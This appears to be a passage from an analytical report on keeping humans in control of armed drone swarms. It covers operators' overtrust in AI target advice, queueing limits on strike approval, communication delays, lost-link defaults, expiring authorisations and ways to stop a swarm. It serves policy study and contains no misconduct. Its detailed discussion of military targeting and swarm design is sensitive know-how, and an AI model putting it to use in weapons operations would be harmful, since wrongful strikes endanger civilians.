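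These percentages cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, so cadets were about half as likely to be misled.

It is less clear that their training was the reason. The cadets had volunteered, took the test three years later than the public, and knew more about AI. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent. The analysis adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but it can't remove every difference between people who choose a military academy and people who don't. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the result.

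They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of distrust of machines, because the figure apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to change it. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519), whether or not they already agreed with it.

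In the nine-country data, people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most easily swayed, which suggests that a short introduction to AI might even increase reliance on it. But this finding only compares people with different levels of knowledge, and nobody in the experiment took a course. Training on the particular system, with examples of its typical mistakes, seems more promising than general lessons about AI.

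### Warnings, explanations and uncertainty

A designer could remind operators on screen that the software makes mistakes, but the evidence conflicts on whether such warnings help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings reduced the bias that non-experts picked up from an AI in a simulated medical task. But in an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, reported by the German research centre TRR 318, people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time, and urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it. People who are told only to distrust the AI still don't know which advice is wrong, so they may reject good advice along with the bad.

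People often fail to notice that a system is deteriorating. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with an AI whose reliability declined. Afterwards, only six mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when asked about changes. A swarm unit could probably detect a decline more reliably if software or a separate team tracked how often the target labels turned out to be wrong.

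Explaining a system's recommendations may not stop operators from approving wrong ones. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment in choosing job applicants. An explanation can make a wrong answer look better supported. For example, a system might identify a vehicle as a launcher "because of the long tube and six wheels", but that description would also fit some lorries carrying pipes.

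Displaying uncertainty makes sense in theory, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the four-drone experiment, busy participants treated the computer's unreliable long-term predictions as if they were as good as its near-term ones. Brzezinski and Cummings (2006), in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, therefore added a bar to the simulator that showed the chance of getting a target's deadline postponed. But every participant had the bar, including the comparison group, so the experiment could not test whether it helped. The bar also showed uncertainty about schedules, not about the identity of targets.

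In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. Comparable members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response is encouraging because it suggests that trained people will use information about reliability, but it did not help them here because the advice was equally likely to be right under both descriptions. A confidence figure on a targeting screen may likewise not reflect accuracy if nobody has checked that nine out of ten targets labelled "90 per cent" are correctly identified.

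### Judging first, giving a reason and asking a second person

Another approach is to have operators make their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. In two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that wrong advice harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before forming their own. But Holbrook and colleagues' participants always gave their own answer first, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

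Having the operator judge first is also hard in a swarm. The software has to select which of many pictures to send, so the operator knows that any picture on the approval screen has been flagged as showing a possible target. One solution would be to mix in pictures that the software has classified as harmless, but this would give the operator more work.

Requiring a written or spoken reason would slow down automatic clicking and give investigators a record to review. None of these experiments tested this requirement for strikes. Holbrook and colleagues cite the nearest evidence, a study in which interventions that made people think more analytically reduced their overtrust in AI when they planned healthy meals. It is unknown whether this would work for a tired operator with 30 seconds. Operators can also fall back on stock reasons, and "matches launcher" adds nothing if it was copied from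 the label. It would be more useful to require the operator to name a feature visible in the picture, or to state whether anyone is standing near the vehicle.

Adding a second reviewer, which looks like the most powerful remedy on paper, helps less when both reviewers see the same picture, as they usually do. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 per cent. But suppose that 10 per cent of wrong targets would fool anybody, and that each reviewer misses about 11 per cent of the rest. Each still misses 20 per cent overall, but both miss about 11 per cent, so the second reviewer catches fewer than half of the wrong targets that the first one misses.

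The benefit shrinks further if the second person knows that the first has approved. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people became about 16 points more confident when a robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random. A second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first decision, preferably using a picture from another drone or angle. The experiments described here did not test two-person review of strikes, so its benefit is unknown, but it would take up two people's time for every proposed strike.

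### Human error without a machine

One could fairly object that all this holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. Before any advice, Holbrook and colleagues' participants got 28 and 35 per cent of their identifications wrong. In the nine-country experiment, people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds without a time limit, barely better than guessing. These participants were untrained, but professionals make terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

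A machine that recognises targets better than people do should not be ignored, but a person who approves its strikes can prevent wrongful ones without being better than the machine. When a strike needs both the machine's proposal and a person's consent, the person's mistakes can only cause a target to be missed or let through an error the machine had already made. For a given set of proposals, the person can therefore only reduce the number of wrongful strikes. An operator who approved everything would prevent none of them, but would cause no more than the machine would have caused alone.

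This protection disappears if the person can also order a strike that the machine advises against, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A system could require the person and the machine to agree before a strike, or call in a second person when they disagree, but a crew that believes it is under attack might not accept either.

A human check can also encourage commanders to use the machine far more. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps, using target-identification software called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Suppose a staff working without software selects 20 targets and gets two wrong. With software, it receives 200 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 16 of the errors without rejecting any valid targets. The share of strikes that hit the wrong target falls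 from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, but the number of such strikes doubles from two to four.

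## How approval time limits mission speed

Software that proposes ten times as many targets also sends ten times as many requests to the people who approve them. Each request has a deadline, because a picture of a moving target soon stops showing where the target is. The time for which evidence counts as fresh enough to act on is the validity window, and three delays have to fit inside it:

waiting + deciding + transmitting ≤ validity window

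The authorisation delay is the time from a confirmed target to the human decision. Most of it consists of waiting and deciding. Waiting is the time a request is in line while the operator handles something else, and deciding starts when the operator turns to the request. Transmitting is the time it takes to send the picture to the operator and the answer back to the drone.

An operator who needs five seconds to decide on each strike limits a swarm to at most 12 strikes a minute, regardless of its size. This limit doesn't apply when strikes go ahead by default unless the operator vetoes them within a set time.

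### The coastal simulation

The digital twin that Borghoff and colleagues published in November 2026 shows how such a window arises. It simulates a stretch of coast measuring 400 by 400 metres. Two drones hover at 12 and 20 metres, and a ground vehicle waits near the shore. A small intruding drone flies in from the sea at 6 metres per second, towards an acoustic sensor, a radio receiver, a radar and a camera fixed to one of the hovering drones.

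If radar and radio reports agree within three seconds of each other, the software treats the object as a possible target. A camera sighting within a further three-second limit makes it a confirmed threat. The supervisor must then authorise the same target, and the threat confirmation and the authorisation must both be valid at the same time before the nearest drone flies to intercept and the ground vehicle moves to observe.

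The table puts the average timings in order, with the four approval delays that the researchers tried.

| Event | Seconds after the first detection |
|---|---|
| Acoustic sensor detects the intruder | 0 |
| Radio receiver detects it | 6.8 |
| Radar detects it | 10.9 |
| Camera detects it | 12.0 |
| Software confirms the threat; with no approval delay, the response starts | 12.2 |
| Approval after 5 seconds; the response starts | 17.2 |
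| Intruder leaves the camera's view | about 20.7 |
| Approval after 10 seconds; the response starts | 22.2 |
| Confirmed threat expires | about 30.7 |
| Approval after 20 seconds; no response | 32.2 |

The evidence took about 12 seconds to assemble because the intruder had to fly into range of one sensor after another, so faster computers would hardly have helped. Timing began at the acoustic sensor's first detection, which is a somewhat arbitrary starting point because that sensor plays no part in confirming a threat. When the researchers switched it off, the figure fell to 5.4 seconds only because they started counting at the radio receiver's first detection.

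Borghoff and colleagues tested each delay 20 times, and all 20 runs at a given delay had the same outcome. Even with 20 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16 per cent. They tested no delays between 10 and 20 seconds, but the threat stayed valid for 17.4 to 19.3 seconds after it was first confirmed, so the cut-off must lie in that range.

The average window of 18.5 seconds has two parts. For about 8.5 seconds, the camera had the intruder in view and kept renewing the confirmation. The last confirmation then stayed valid for another 10 seconds, a limit the researchers had set. If they had set it to 20 seconds, the window would have averaged about 28.5 seconds and the slowest approvals would have arrived in time, but the camera images behind those approvals would have been no more recent.

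Even when approval came after 10 seconds, the camera had lost the intruder about 1.5 seconds earlier, so the intruder was already some 9 metres beyond its last recorded position. An interceptor in the twin flies to that position, waits there, and returns home if no new sighting arrives. The researchers counted every response that started, whether or not it would have stopped the intruder.

A lifetime in seconds is a crude measure of how fresh evidence is, because intruders fly at different speeds. In 10 seconds, this intruder flies 60 metres, but one travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 200. Borghoff and colleagues advise designers to consider the expected decision time when setting the lifetime, but accept that a longer lifetime raises the risk of acting on stale evidence. Their other suggestion, a steerable camera, seems better, because it would lengthen the window by keeping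 the target in view. It would also help with intruders from other directions. When the intruder came from the rear or the far east of the area, the fixed camera never had it in view, and none of the 20 runs for either direction led to a response, even with no approval delay.

Borghoff and colleagues plan to replace the scripted supervisor with real people at a console, which could show whether 18.5 seconds is enough for a good decision.

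### A queue in front of one approver

The coastal scenario had one intruder, so there was no queue. Suppose instead that confirmed threats keep arriving at random and that each stays valid for 18.5 seconds. One operator decides on them in order of arrival, taking 5 seconds each on average. In the simplest queue model, the gaps between threats and the decision times both follow exponential distributions, with many short values and a few long ones.

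Let λ be the number of threats arriving per second and μ the number the operator can decide per second, here 1/5 = 0.2. The mean time from a threat's arrival to the decision is

T = 1/(μ − λ)

and the share of decisions that take longer than t seconds is e^(−(μ − λ)t).

With a threat every 10 seconds, λ is 0.1, the mean time is 1/(0.2 − 0.1) = 10 seconds, and the share of decisions that come too late is e^(−0.1 × 18.5), or about 16 per cent. If the rate of threats rises by 60 per cent, to one every 6.25 seconds, λ is 0.16, the mean time is 25 seconds, and the share of late decisions triples to about 48 per cent.

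Most late decisions are late because the threat has to wait while the operator handles earlier ones. If the operator were always free when a threat appeared, only 2.5 per cent of decisions would miss the window. To keep late decisions to 5 per cent, the operator could take only one threat every 26 seconds and would be busy 19 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent threshold from the fan-out experiments is far too high for a deadline this short, since a third of decisions would be late at that level.

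In a busy queue, small changes in decision time have large effects. With a threat every 6.25 seconds, cutting the mean decision time from 5 to 4 seconds would reduce the late share from 48 to 19 per cent. Raising it to 6 seconds would increase the late share to 88 per cent, but the extra second might let the operator notice somebody standing beside the target. Requiring every decision to take at least five seconds would raise the mean to 6.8 seconds, above the 6.25 seconds between threats, so the queue would grow indefinitely.

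As in the veto example, the model overestimates delays because it keeps expired requests in the queue, which a real system would delete. It also treats attackers' arrivals as random, but attackers could arrive together and cause longer delays. If four threats become valid at the same moment and each decision takes exactly 5 seconds, the operator decides on the last one after 20 seconds, by which time the request has expired.

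### Adding a second approver

A second person can speed up the mission by sharing the work or slow it down by checking it. In the table, "late" again means later than 18.5 seconds.

| | A threat every 10 seconds | A threat every 6.25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10 s on average, 16% late | 25 s on average, 48% late |
| Two approvers sharing one queue, either of whom can decide | 5.3 s, 3% late | 6.0 s, 4% late |
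| Two approvers in turn, both of whom must agree | 20 s, 45% late | 50 s, 83% late |

Sharing works well because a threat has to wait only when both people are busy. If a mean time of 10 seconds is acceptable, two people sharing a queue can each handle 41 per cent more threats in this model than one person working alone. Morgansen (2012) similarly predicted up to 50 per cent more vehicles per operator when several operators share a queue. Both figures are calculations, and they leave out the time operators need to work out who is dealing with what, which was a problem for the two commanders at Fort Campbell.

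Requiring two people to agree doubles the average time if they decide one after the other and the first passes every request on. If they instead review each request separately but at the same time, the drone waits only for the slower answer, and the averages fall to about 14 and 35 seconds. This is still slower than using one approver, but it keeps the two judgements independent.

### The naval queueing model

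A real operator has other things to do when no request is waiting. *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory* (DiVita, Morris and Osga, 2005) includes these other activities in a queueing model and compares the model with the work of one air-defence coordinator. The coordinator was on a team of four in a simulated 90-minute scenario set in the Sea of Japan. A display listed the coordinator's tasks, such as sending a report on an aircraft. The comparison covers the first 33 minutes, when tasks arrived at a steady rate.

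A new task came every 42 seconds on average and took about 20 seconds to pick and complete, so the coordinator was busy with listed tasks roughly half the time. Even so, the average task took 40.9 seconds from appearing on the display to completion, about half of which was waiting.

The model extends the simple queue in two ways. Task times consist of several stages, which makes them less variable. And when the list is empty, the operator takes what queueing theorists call a vacation, which here means studying other displays, and finishes that before starting a new task. These vacations lasted about 8.5 seconds on average. For exponential task times, the extended formula is

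T = 1/(μ − λ) + 1/v

where 1/v is the mean length of a vacation. An operator who usefully watches the map in quiet moments thus adds to the delay of every request. In the full model, vacations account for about 8 of the 20 seconds of waiting and the queue for the other 12.

DiVita and colleagues predicted 40.7 and 40.8 seconds, depending on whether the operator put urgent tasks first. The agreement is not an independent test of the model, because they took the arrival and task times from the same 33 minutes and chose the number of stages to fit them. An earlier version with more variable task times gave 44.9 seconds. The length of the vacations came from a separate computer model of the operator, and the data cover only one person and 46 tasks. The study is good evidence that a queue can describe such work, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how another crew will perform.

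The average wait of 20 seconds was longer than the validity window in the coastal simulation. Most of these tasks were routine, though, and urgent ones could have gone to the front of the queue. With the published rates, the model's formula gives a mean wait of about 11 seconds for urgent tasks with priority. They would still have to wait because the operator finishes the current task first.

One engagement may also need several decisions. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes later work from the same naval research centre, in which one operator defends a simulated oil platform with air, surface and underwater vehicles. The operator sends a surface vehicle to an unknown contact, judges the picture it takes there, assigns an underwater vehicle to any enemy, and orders the attack. Each enemy therefore enters the operator's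 queue four times. The article gives no results, but if each pass through the queue took 10 seconds, as in the quieter example above, human decisions would add 40 seconds per enemy to the vehicles' travel time.

### Control delay in simulated air combat

When a person only approves or refuses, transmission usually takes up the smallest part of the available time. A two-second link delay would leave 16.5 of the 18.5 seconds, raising the shares of late decisions in the one-approver example from 16 to 19 per cent and from 48 to 52 per cent. The same delay can make remote steering unworkable.

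In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, Thirtyacre measured how control delay affected 29 experienced fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator. Each flew 12 dogfights against a computer-controlled opponent, six starting at high speed and six at low speed. The delay between moving the controls and seeing the result was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 seconds, in varying order. Pilots scored 1 for the best possible position, directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 for the reverse.

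A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and pilots often failed to notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score was 0.41 lower in the high-speed fights and 0.47 lower in the low-speed ones. Pilots rolled too far or not far enough and lost control of their speed. In trials before the main experiment, delays of 1.5 seconds or more often ended with the aircraft hitting the ground. Thirtyacre concludes that delays of up to 0.25 seconds are acceptable for manual control and that delays of more than 1.25 seconds are not.

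Long-distance satellite links typically take 0.25 to 1 second each way. A round trip therefore typically takes at least half a second, twice the delay that pilots could ignore.

Average scores stayed positive at 1.25 seconds, but the simulated aircraft could turn much harder than its opponent. In an even match, the same loss would put the pilot firmly on the defensive. The scores measure only position, because the simulation left out weapons and sensors.

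Thirtyacre argues that a slow link has a similar effect to slow human thinking, and that the two compound each other. The two delays certainly add up in the time budget, but the experiment varied only the link, so it can't show whether their combined harm is greater than the sum of their separate harms.

For a swarm, these results matter most during the final approach. With a one-second delay in each direction, the operator sees the target as it was a second ago, and an abort command takes another second to arrive. At 20 metres per second, the drone covers 40 metres in those two seconds. An operator who must guide the drone by hand through the final approach is in much the same position as the pilots.

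### Saving time before and during the decision

Alerting the supervisor earlier could save time without shortening their review. In the coastal simulation, the supervisor's delay started at the camera's confirmation, 12 seconds after the first detection. A human supervisor alerted at the first detection could have used those seconds to look at the map and check for friendly aircraft, and still have decided after the confirmation. Earlier alerts would take up more of the supervisor's attention, because many early detections will turn out to be birds or fishing boats. Borghoff and colleagues did not test earlier alerts.

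Software can also help people search faster. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017) describes an aid that helped people searching simulated landscapes for targets decide faster without performing worse. Saving a second matters a great deal in a busy queue, as the example showed. But spotting a vehicle is simpler than deciding whether to destroy it, and it is uncertain whether that decision can be sped up as safely.

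Software that answers immediately may change the operator's job. Goodman (2016), in *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams*, had people and software share the work of drawing routes for spaceships in a computer game. How long the software waited before acting significantly affected the team's performance and who did what. Goodman reasoned that very quick software would leave the person to supervise, while slow software would lead the person to do the work. If this carries over to target approval, an instant recommendation may save time mainly because the operator checks the software's answer instead of judging the situation.

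An operator who is short of time may do best to skip some requests. In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010) assumed that an operator's chance of being right is low at first, rises steeply with time spent on a task, then levels off. They proved that, for identical tasks and a fixed total time, the best policy divides the time equally among some of the tasks and may ignore the rest.

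Suppose an operator who spends t seconds on a threat has a 1/(1 + e^(5 − t)) chance of making the right decision, and has 18.5 seconds in total for four threats. Spending 4.6 seconds on each gives a 41 per cent chance of being right each time, or 1.6 correct decisions on average. Skipping one threat leaves 6.2 seconds for each of the others, which raises the chance to 76 per cent and the average to 2.3 correct decisions.

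Srivastava and colleagues do not penalize wrong decisions. If a wrong decision in this example did as much harm as a right one did good, the operator would do best to skip two threats and spend over nine seconds on each of the others. When strikes require approval, the drone doesn't strike if the operator skips the request.

### Filtering, group approval and prior approval

The threats in that example are identical, so it doesn't matter which one the operator skips. In practice, someone has to choose which threat to skip, and commanders will be tempted to leave that choice to software. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) proposes software that ranks attacking drones by priority while a human approves or changes the list.

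If a filter removes half of the requests in the busy example, the mean time to a decision falls from 25 to about 8 seconds, and the share of decisions that come late falls from 48 to 11 per cent. The operator still has as long as before for each remaining request, but no human judges the requests that the filter removes.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) shows how such sorting can go wrong in a simulated perimeter defence run by language models. A cheap model called a civilian camera drone "the primary threat" and predicted that it would breach the perimeter in 17.5 seconds. A more capable model identified the drone as civilian and advised against sending a defender. An operator who saw the cheap model's list would lose time on the false alarm but could still correct it. The opposite mistake is harder for a human to correct, because the operator never sees a hostile drone that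 the filter labels as civilian.

Filtering becomes hard to avoid as software produces more proposals. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) describes a 2025 US Air Force experiment in which software recommended weapons for given targets in under ten seconds. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At five seconds per solution, one person would need more than eight hours to review one program's output. A commander needs only a few of the roughly 300 solutions to each problem, so a person or program must choose which ones to show.

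The quality of the proposals varied. Henley mentions one algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, a figure that a single adjustment could have raised above 90 per cent. An Air Force colonel quoted by Breaking Defense said that in a follow-up experiment, software produced recommendations up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods, and 97 per cent of the best software's recommendations were viable. The speed gain applies only to making proposals, so if human review takes as long as before, faster proposals only lengthen the queue for approval.

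Group approval lets one decision cover several targets. If four threats arrive together, an operator would take 20 seconds to approve them one by one but only 5 to approve them as a group. This works only if the threats arrive together. If one arrives every 6.25 seconds, the first waits 18.75 seconds for the fourth and expires before the group is complete.

An operator who approves targets as a group no longer judges whether each one belongs in it. Four enemy drones flying in formation over open sea may need little individual checking, but four vehicles in a village need a great deal. If each vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of being the wrong target, independently of the others, the group has a 34 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. An operator who looks closely at all four pictures will find more of the mistakes but lose most of the time that grouping saved.

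With prior approval, the swarm can act without waiting for a human decision. For example, a commander might authorise it, until midnight, to intercept any drone that crosses a certain line at sea. The coastal runs without delay give an idea of the gain. The response started 10 seconds sooner than with a ten-second approval, when the intruder was 60 metres further away. But nobody then judges whether a particular drone is one the commander meant to intercept, and it may belong to the coastguard or to someone filming the cliffs.

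A compromise is to approve one target for a short time, which is 15 seconds in the twin. During that time, the approval can take effect more than once if the camera keeps confirming the threat. In an early version, the software treated each new confirmation as a new mission and assigned it to whichever drone was nearest at that moment. As a result, both drones chased the same intruder and collided. Borghoff and colleagues fixed the fault by letting the software assign each target only once.

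## Lost communications and stopping a swarm

A 15-second approval expires on its own. But if a commander authorises a swarm until midnight and decides at eleven to call it off, someone has to send the drones an order to stop. That order works only if a communications link delivers it before the drones strike and a system on board carries it out.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that operators may retain formal responsibility but lose the practical conditions for interrupting a system. The operator of a jammed swarm may still have to answer for its strikes even though the stop button no longer works.

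A working link can also be too slow, because an order that passes from drone to drone is delayed at each hop. If each hop takes two seconds, a drone five hops from the operator receives the order after ten seconds.

The coastal simulation by Borghoff and colleagues showed that a veto is reliable only if something other than the supervised component enforces it. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, apply a similar principle to unarmed search-and-rescue swarms. They treat the software that coordinates the swarm as untrusted and give each drone a separate hardware monitor that can limit its speed, land it or send it home. By their calculation, this could keep uncontrolled crashes below one per ten million flight hours if the monitor catches more than 99.91 per cent of flight-critical faults.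 The design has not been built. Such a monitor can't replace the operator's judgement, because it can check a battery's voltage but not whether a lorry belongs to a farmer. It could still enforce an order as simple as "stop".

According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US military has some weapons that can operate fully autonomously but fields them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. These rules govern how people use the weapon, and if the communications link fails, nobody can correct a wrong setting.

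### What the drones do when contact is lost

Designers have to decide beforehand what a drone should do if it loses contact with its operator. If the operator must approve each strike, losing contact prevents any strike not yet approved. If the operator instead has a set time to veto each strike, the strike goes ahead unless the software treats the loss of contact as a veto.

They also have to define when communications count as lost. In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, a drone returns to base if its signal becomes too weak or if it goes a set time without receiving a heartbeat, a regular message from the rest of the swarm showing that the link works. Drones that could receive messages from one another but not from their operator might therefore carry on, unless each also checked for a signal from the ground station.

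Returning to base is the safest default for human control, because the drones stop attacking when nobody can supervise them. But it lets an enemy defeat the mission with a jammer, which may also disrupt the navigation the drones need to get home. Giacomossi and colleagues' design lands a drone when satellite positioning becomes too poor. This is sensible for a rescue drone, but an armed drone would leave its explosives wherever it landed.

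A drone that waits can continue its mission after a short interruption, and the operator regains control when the link returns. But waiting drains the battery. The small drones in the Fort Campbell exercise flew for 10 to 20 minutes, so a five-minute wait would use a quarter to half of a flight. The target may also leave during the wait, and the operator has to catch up on five minutes of events before deciding anything. A designer can combine the two defaults by having the drone wait for a minute and then go home.

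Drones can also continue unarmed, searching and recording while the software blocks any use of force. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Valkyrie, a Norwegian military research system, has demonstrated searches without communications. Continuing unarmed keeps the decision to strike with a person and saves much of the mission, though the drones may have to return before anyone can use their findings. But Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, points out that an unarmed swarm could stray into foreign airspace, where the other side may be unable to tell that it is unarmed.

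Letting the drones continue the whole mission best preserves their chances of success under jamming, but it weakens human control the most, because a person who was on the loop is now out of it. A narrower rule lets the drones finish only those engagements for which a person has already chosen the target. That person has at least judged the actual target, although the judgement may be out of date. If the drones may also choose new targets, an enemy who jams the link to protect soldiers leaves those soldiers facing a swarm that nobody can call off.

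### Authorisations that expire

If a drone's authorisation lasts until the operator revokes it, the drone may continue after losing contact. Setting the authorisation to expire unless the operator renews it means the drone must stop when the time runs out, which requires only a reliable clock on the drone and no working link.

Choosing how long the authorisation should last is difficult. Suppose the operator's console renews a 25-second authorisation every 10 seconds, and one message in five gets lost. After each renewal that arrives, there is a 4 per cent chance that the next two will fail and the authorisation will lapse by accident. With a 45-second authorisation, four renewals in a row would have to fail, and the chance of that is 0.16 per cent. But after a real loss of contact, a drone could keep its authority for up to 45 seconds and fly 900 metres, compared with 25 seconds and 500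 metres. Jamming tends to block several messages in a row, so accidental lapses would probably be more common than these percentages.

An automatic renewal also shows only that the link works. If commanders want a renewal to show that a person still agrees, the operator has to do it by hand, which takes attention away from other drones.

An authorisation's expiry also has to apply to missions already released under it. In Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, an authorisation lasts 15 seconds, but each mission released under it stays valid for ten seconds after release. A mission released at the last moment can therefore outlast its authorisation. For an armed drone, expiry would prevent a strike only if the drone checked its authorisation again during the final approach.

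The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the link is down, the weapon can only end the engagement.

### A simulation of slow and sparse links

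The most detailed evidence on how poor communications affect such missions comes from Southern's 2010 MIT master's thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*. Southern ran 3,780 simulated ten-minute missions in which four drones and a ground station searched for ten moving targets. An armed drone could attack a hostile target only after the operator had approved the launch and while another drone tracked the target.

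The operator was a computer model based on an earlier experiment with 30 people. It took about four seconds on average to approve a launch, and it never refused. With perfect communications, its results did not differ significantly from those of the real operators.

Southern varied the delay on each link from 0 to 10 seconds and compared three networks. In the first, every node had a direct link to every other node. In the second, the drones formed two pairs that could reach each other only through the ground station. In the third, messages travelled one way around a ring. The table gives averages over all delays.

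| | Fully connected | Two pairs | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way links | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Area searched | 61.2% | 61.2% | 60.7% |
| Targets found | 54.2% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Time that targets stayed tracked | 92.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | 28.1% | 27.3% | 19.5% |

Delays affected strikes much more than searching. Any delay reduced the area searched and the targets found by about 2 to 4 percentage points, but longer delays made little further difference. The share of hostile targets destroyed fell by 15 to 17 points between no delay and a ten-second delay, depending on which of the thesis's figures one uses. Tracking fell by about 4 points in the two better networks and 15 in the ring.

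This makes sense because a strike needs a series of messages. A drone reports the target, the operator approves a plan, the drones agree on who does what, and the operator approves the launch. In the ring with ten-second delays, a message from the ground station took 40 seconds to reach the last drone. The network with two pairs did as well as the full one despite having eight fewer links, probably because every drone still had a direct link to the ground station.

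Southern also tested whether operators could compensate by reviewing the drones' plan more often, at intervals from 120 seconds down to 30, and found no evidence that this helped.

The thesis provides good evidence about mission success but little about human control, since the simulated operator never refused a strike or called one off. Links were slow or missing, but no drone lost contact completely. The model also imitated the behavior of people who had worked with perfect communications, and Southern acknowledges that real operators might behave differently with long delays. Still, the results give some support to the unarmed default, because searching depended less on good links than the rest of the mission did.

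### Predicting what the group will do

Choosing a default is easier than foreseeing how a whole swarm will carry it out. According to Verbruggen, engineers can check that each drone meets its specification, but they can't use the individual drones' programming to verify how the group will behave. One reason is the number of possible combinations. Twelve drones with five modes each have 244 million, even before considering their positions, the weather or the enemy.

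Engineers can instead try to prove properties of the swarm as a whole, but Verbruggen explains that such proofs often fail in practice because messages arrive at different times and no drone knows the state of the whole swarm. Designers also add some randomness so that the drones don't all do the same thing at once.

A correct order can do harm if it comes at the wrong moment. For example, repeated orders to regroup can scatter a partly scattered swarm further. The operator may therefore do better to wait, but an operator trying to prevent a strike can't. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it may be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm behaves dangerously. She considers these problems most serious in decentralised swarms, which are the most resistant to jamming but may also be the hardest for an operator to predict.

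Verbruggen thought researchers might eventually solve the verification problem. Seven years later, Giacomossi and colleagues still describe emergent behaviour (group behaviour that nobody programmed into the individual drones) as an obstacle to certification. They limit what each drone can do instead of predicting how the group will behave.

The collision in the early version of the coastal simulation shows a weakness in that approach. Both drones were following their instructions and had active safety monitors when they converged on the same intruder. Each monitor's proximity sensor covered only the area straight ahead, and the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. Better sensors might have prevented this collision, but limits on individual drones protect the group only against dangers that a single drone can detect.

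Researchers can at least test specific guarantees about how the group behaves. In 20 runs of the coastal simulation in which the supervisor refused permission, the system confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run but never released a mission. This result is encouraging for a system of three vehicles, but Borghoff and colleagues say that testing contested communication links will require real hardware.

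### Stopping some of the drones

In a swarm like Auterion's, stopping one drone may not spare its target, because another drone can take over.

Designers usually want the remaining drones to take over when one goes silent. In Giacomossi and colleagues' design for rescue searches, the other drones divide up the silent drone's search area so that all of it still gets searched.

The operator therefore needs to be able to cancel a target as well as stop a drone. Stopping the drone is enough if its camera has failed. But if the operator has just seen a child beside the launcher, every drone has to be barred from attacking that launcher, including drones that arrive later. The cancellation can still fail if the swarm loses sight of the launcher and then lists it as a new target. Southern's simulated system dealt with this by asking the operator to confirm the identity of a lost target when a drone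 found it again.

All the drones also have to receive the order. If each of 30 drones has a 95 per cent chance of receiving a broadcast, independently of the others, all 30 receive it only 21 per cent of the time. Sending it three times raises this to 99.6 per cent if each broadcast fails independently, but a hill that blocks the first will probably block the next two as well. The drone behind the hill may detect only that its neighbour has withdrawn, and take over the cancelled target. If the authorisation to attack that target expired before the drone struck, the drone would stop even without receiving the order.

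The operator may have trouble telling whether the order worked. A drone that has stopped transmitting could have obeyed, crashed or flown behind a hill. Verbruggen reports that operators struggle to judge a swarm's state and that its visible shape can be misleading. Even in the Norwegian programme, where trainees operated at most three drones, they were uncertain which tasks the drones would continue, although Stensrud and colleagues report that the automatic responses to lost links and low batteries worked reliably.

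The U.S. Department of Defense requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions and transparent feedback on its status. For a swarm, that feedback should show which drones have received the order to stop, which have confirmed stopping, and which have not replied. In Southern's ring with ten-second delays, a reply from any drone would reach the operator 50 seconds after the order went out. Until then, the operator would not know whether the drone had stopped or was still flying to the target.

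## Swarms with and without a human in simulation

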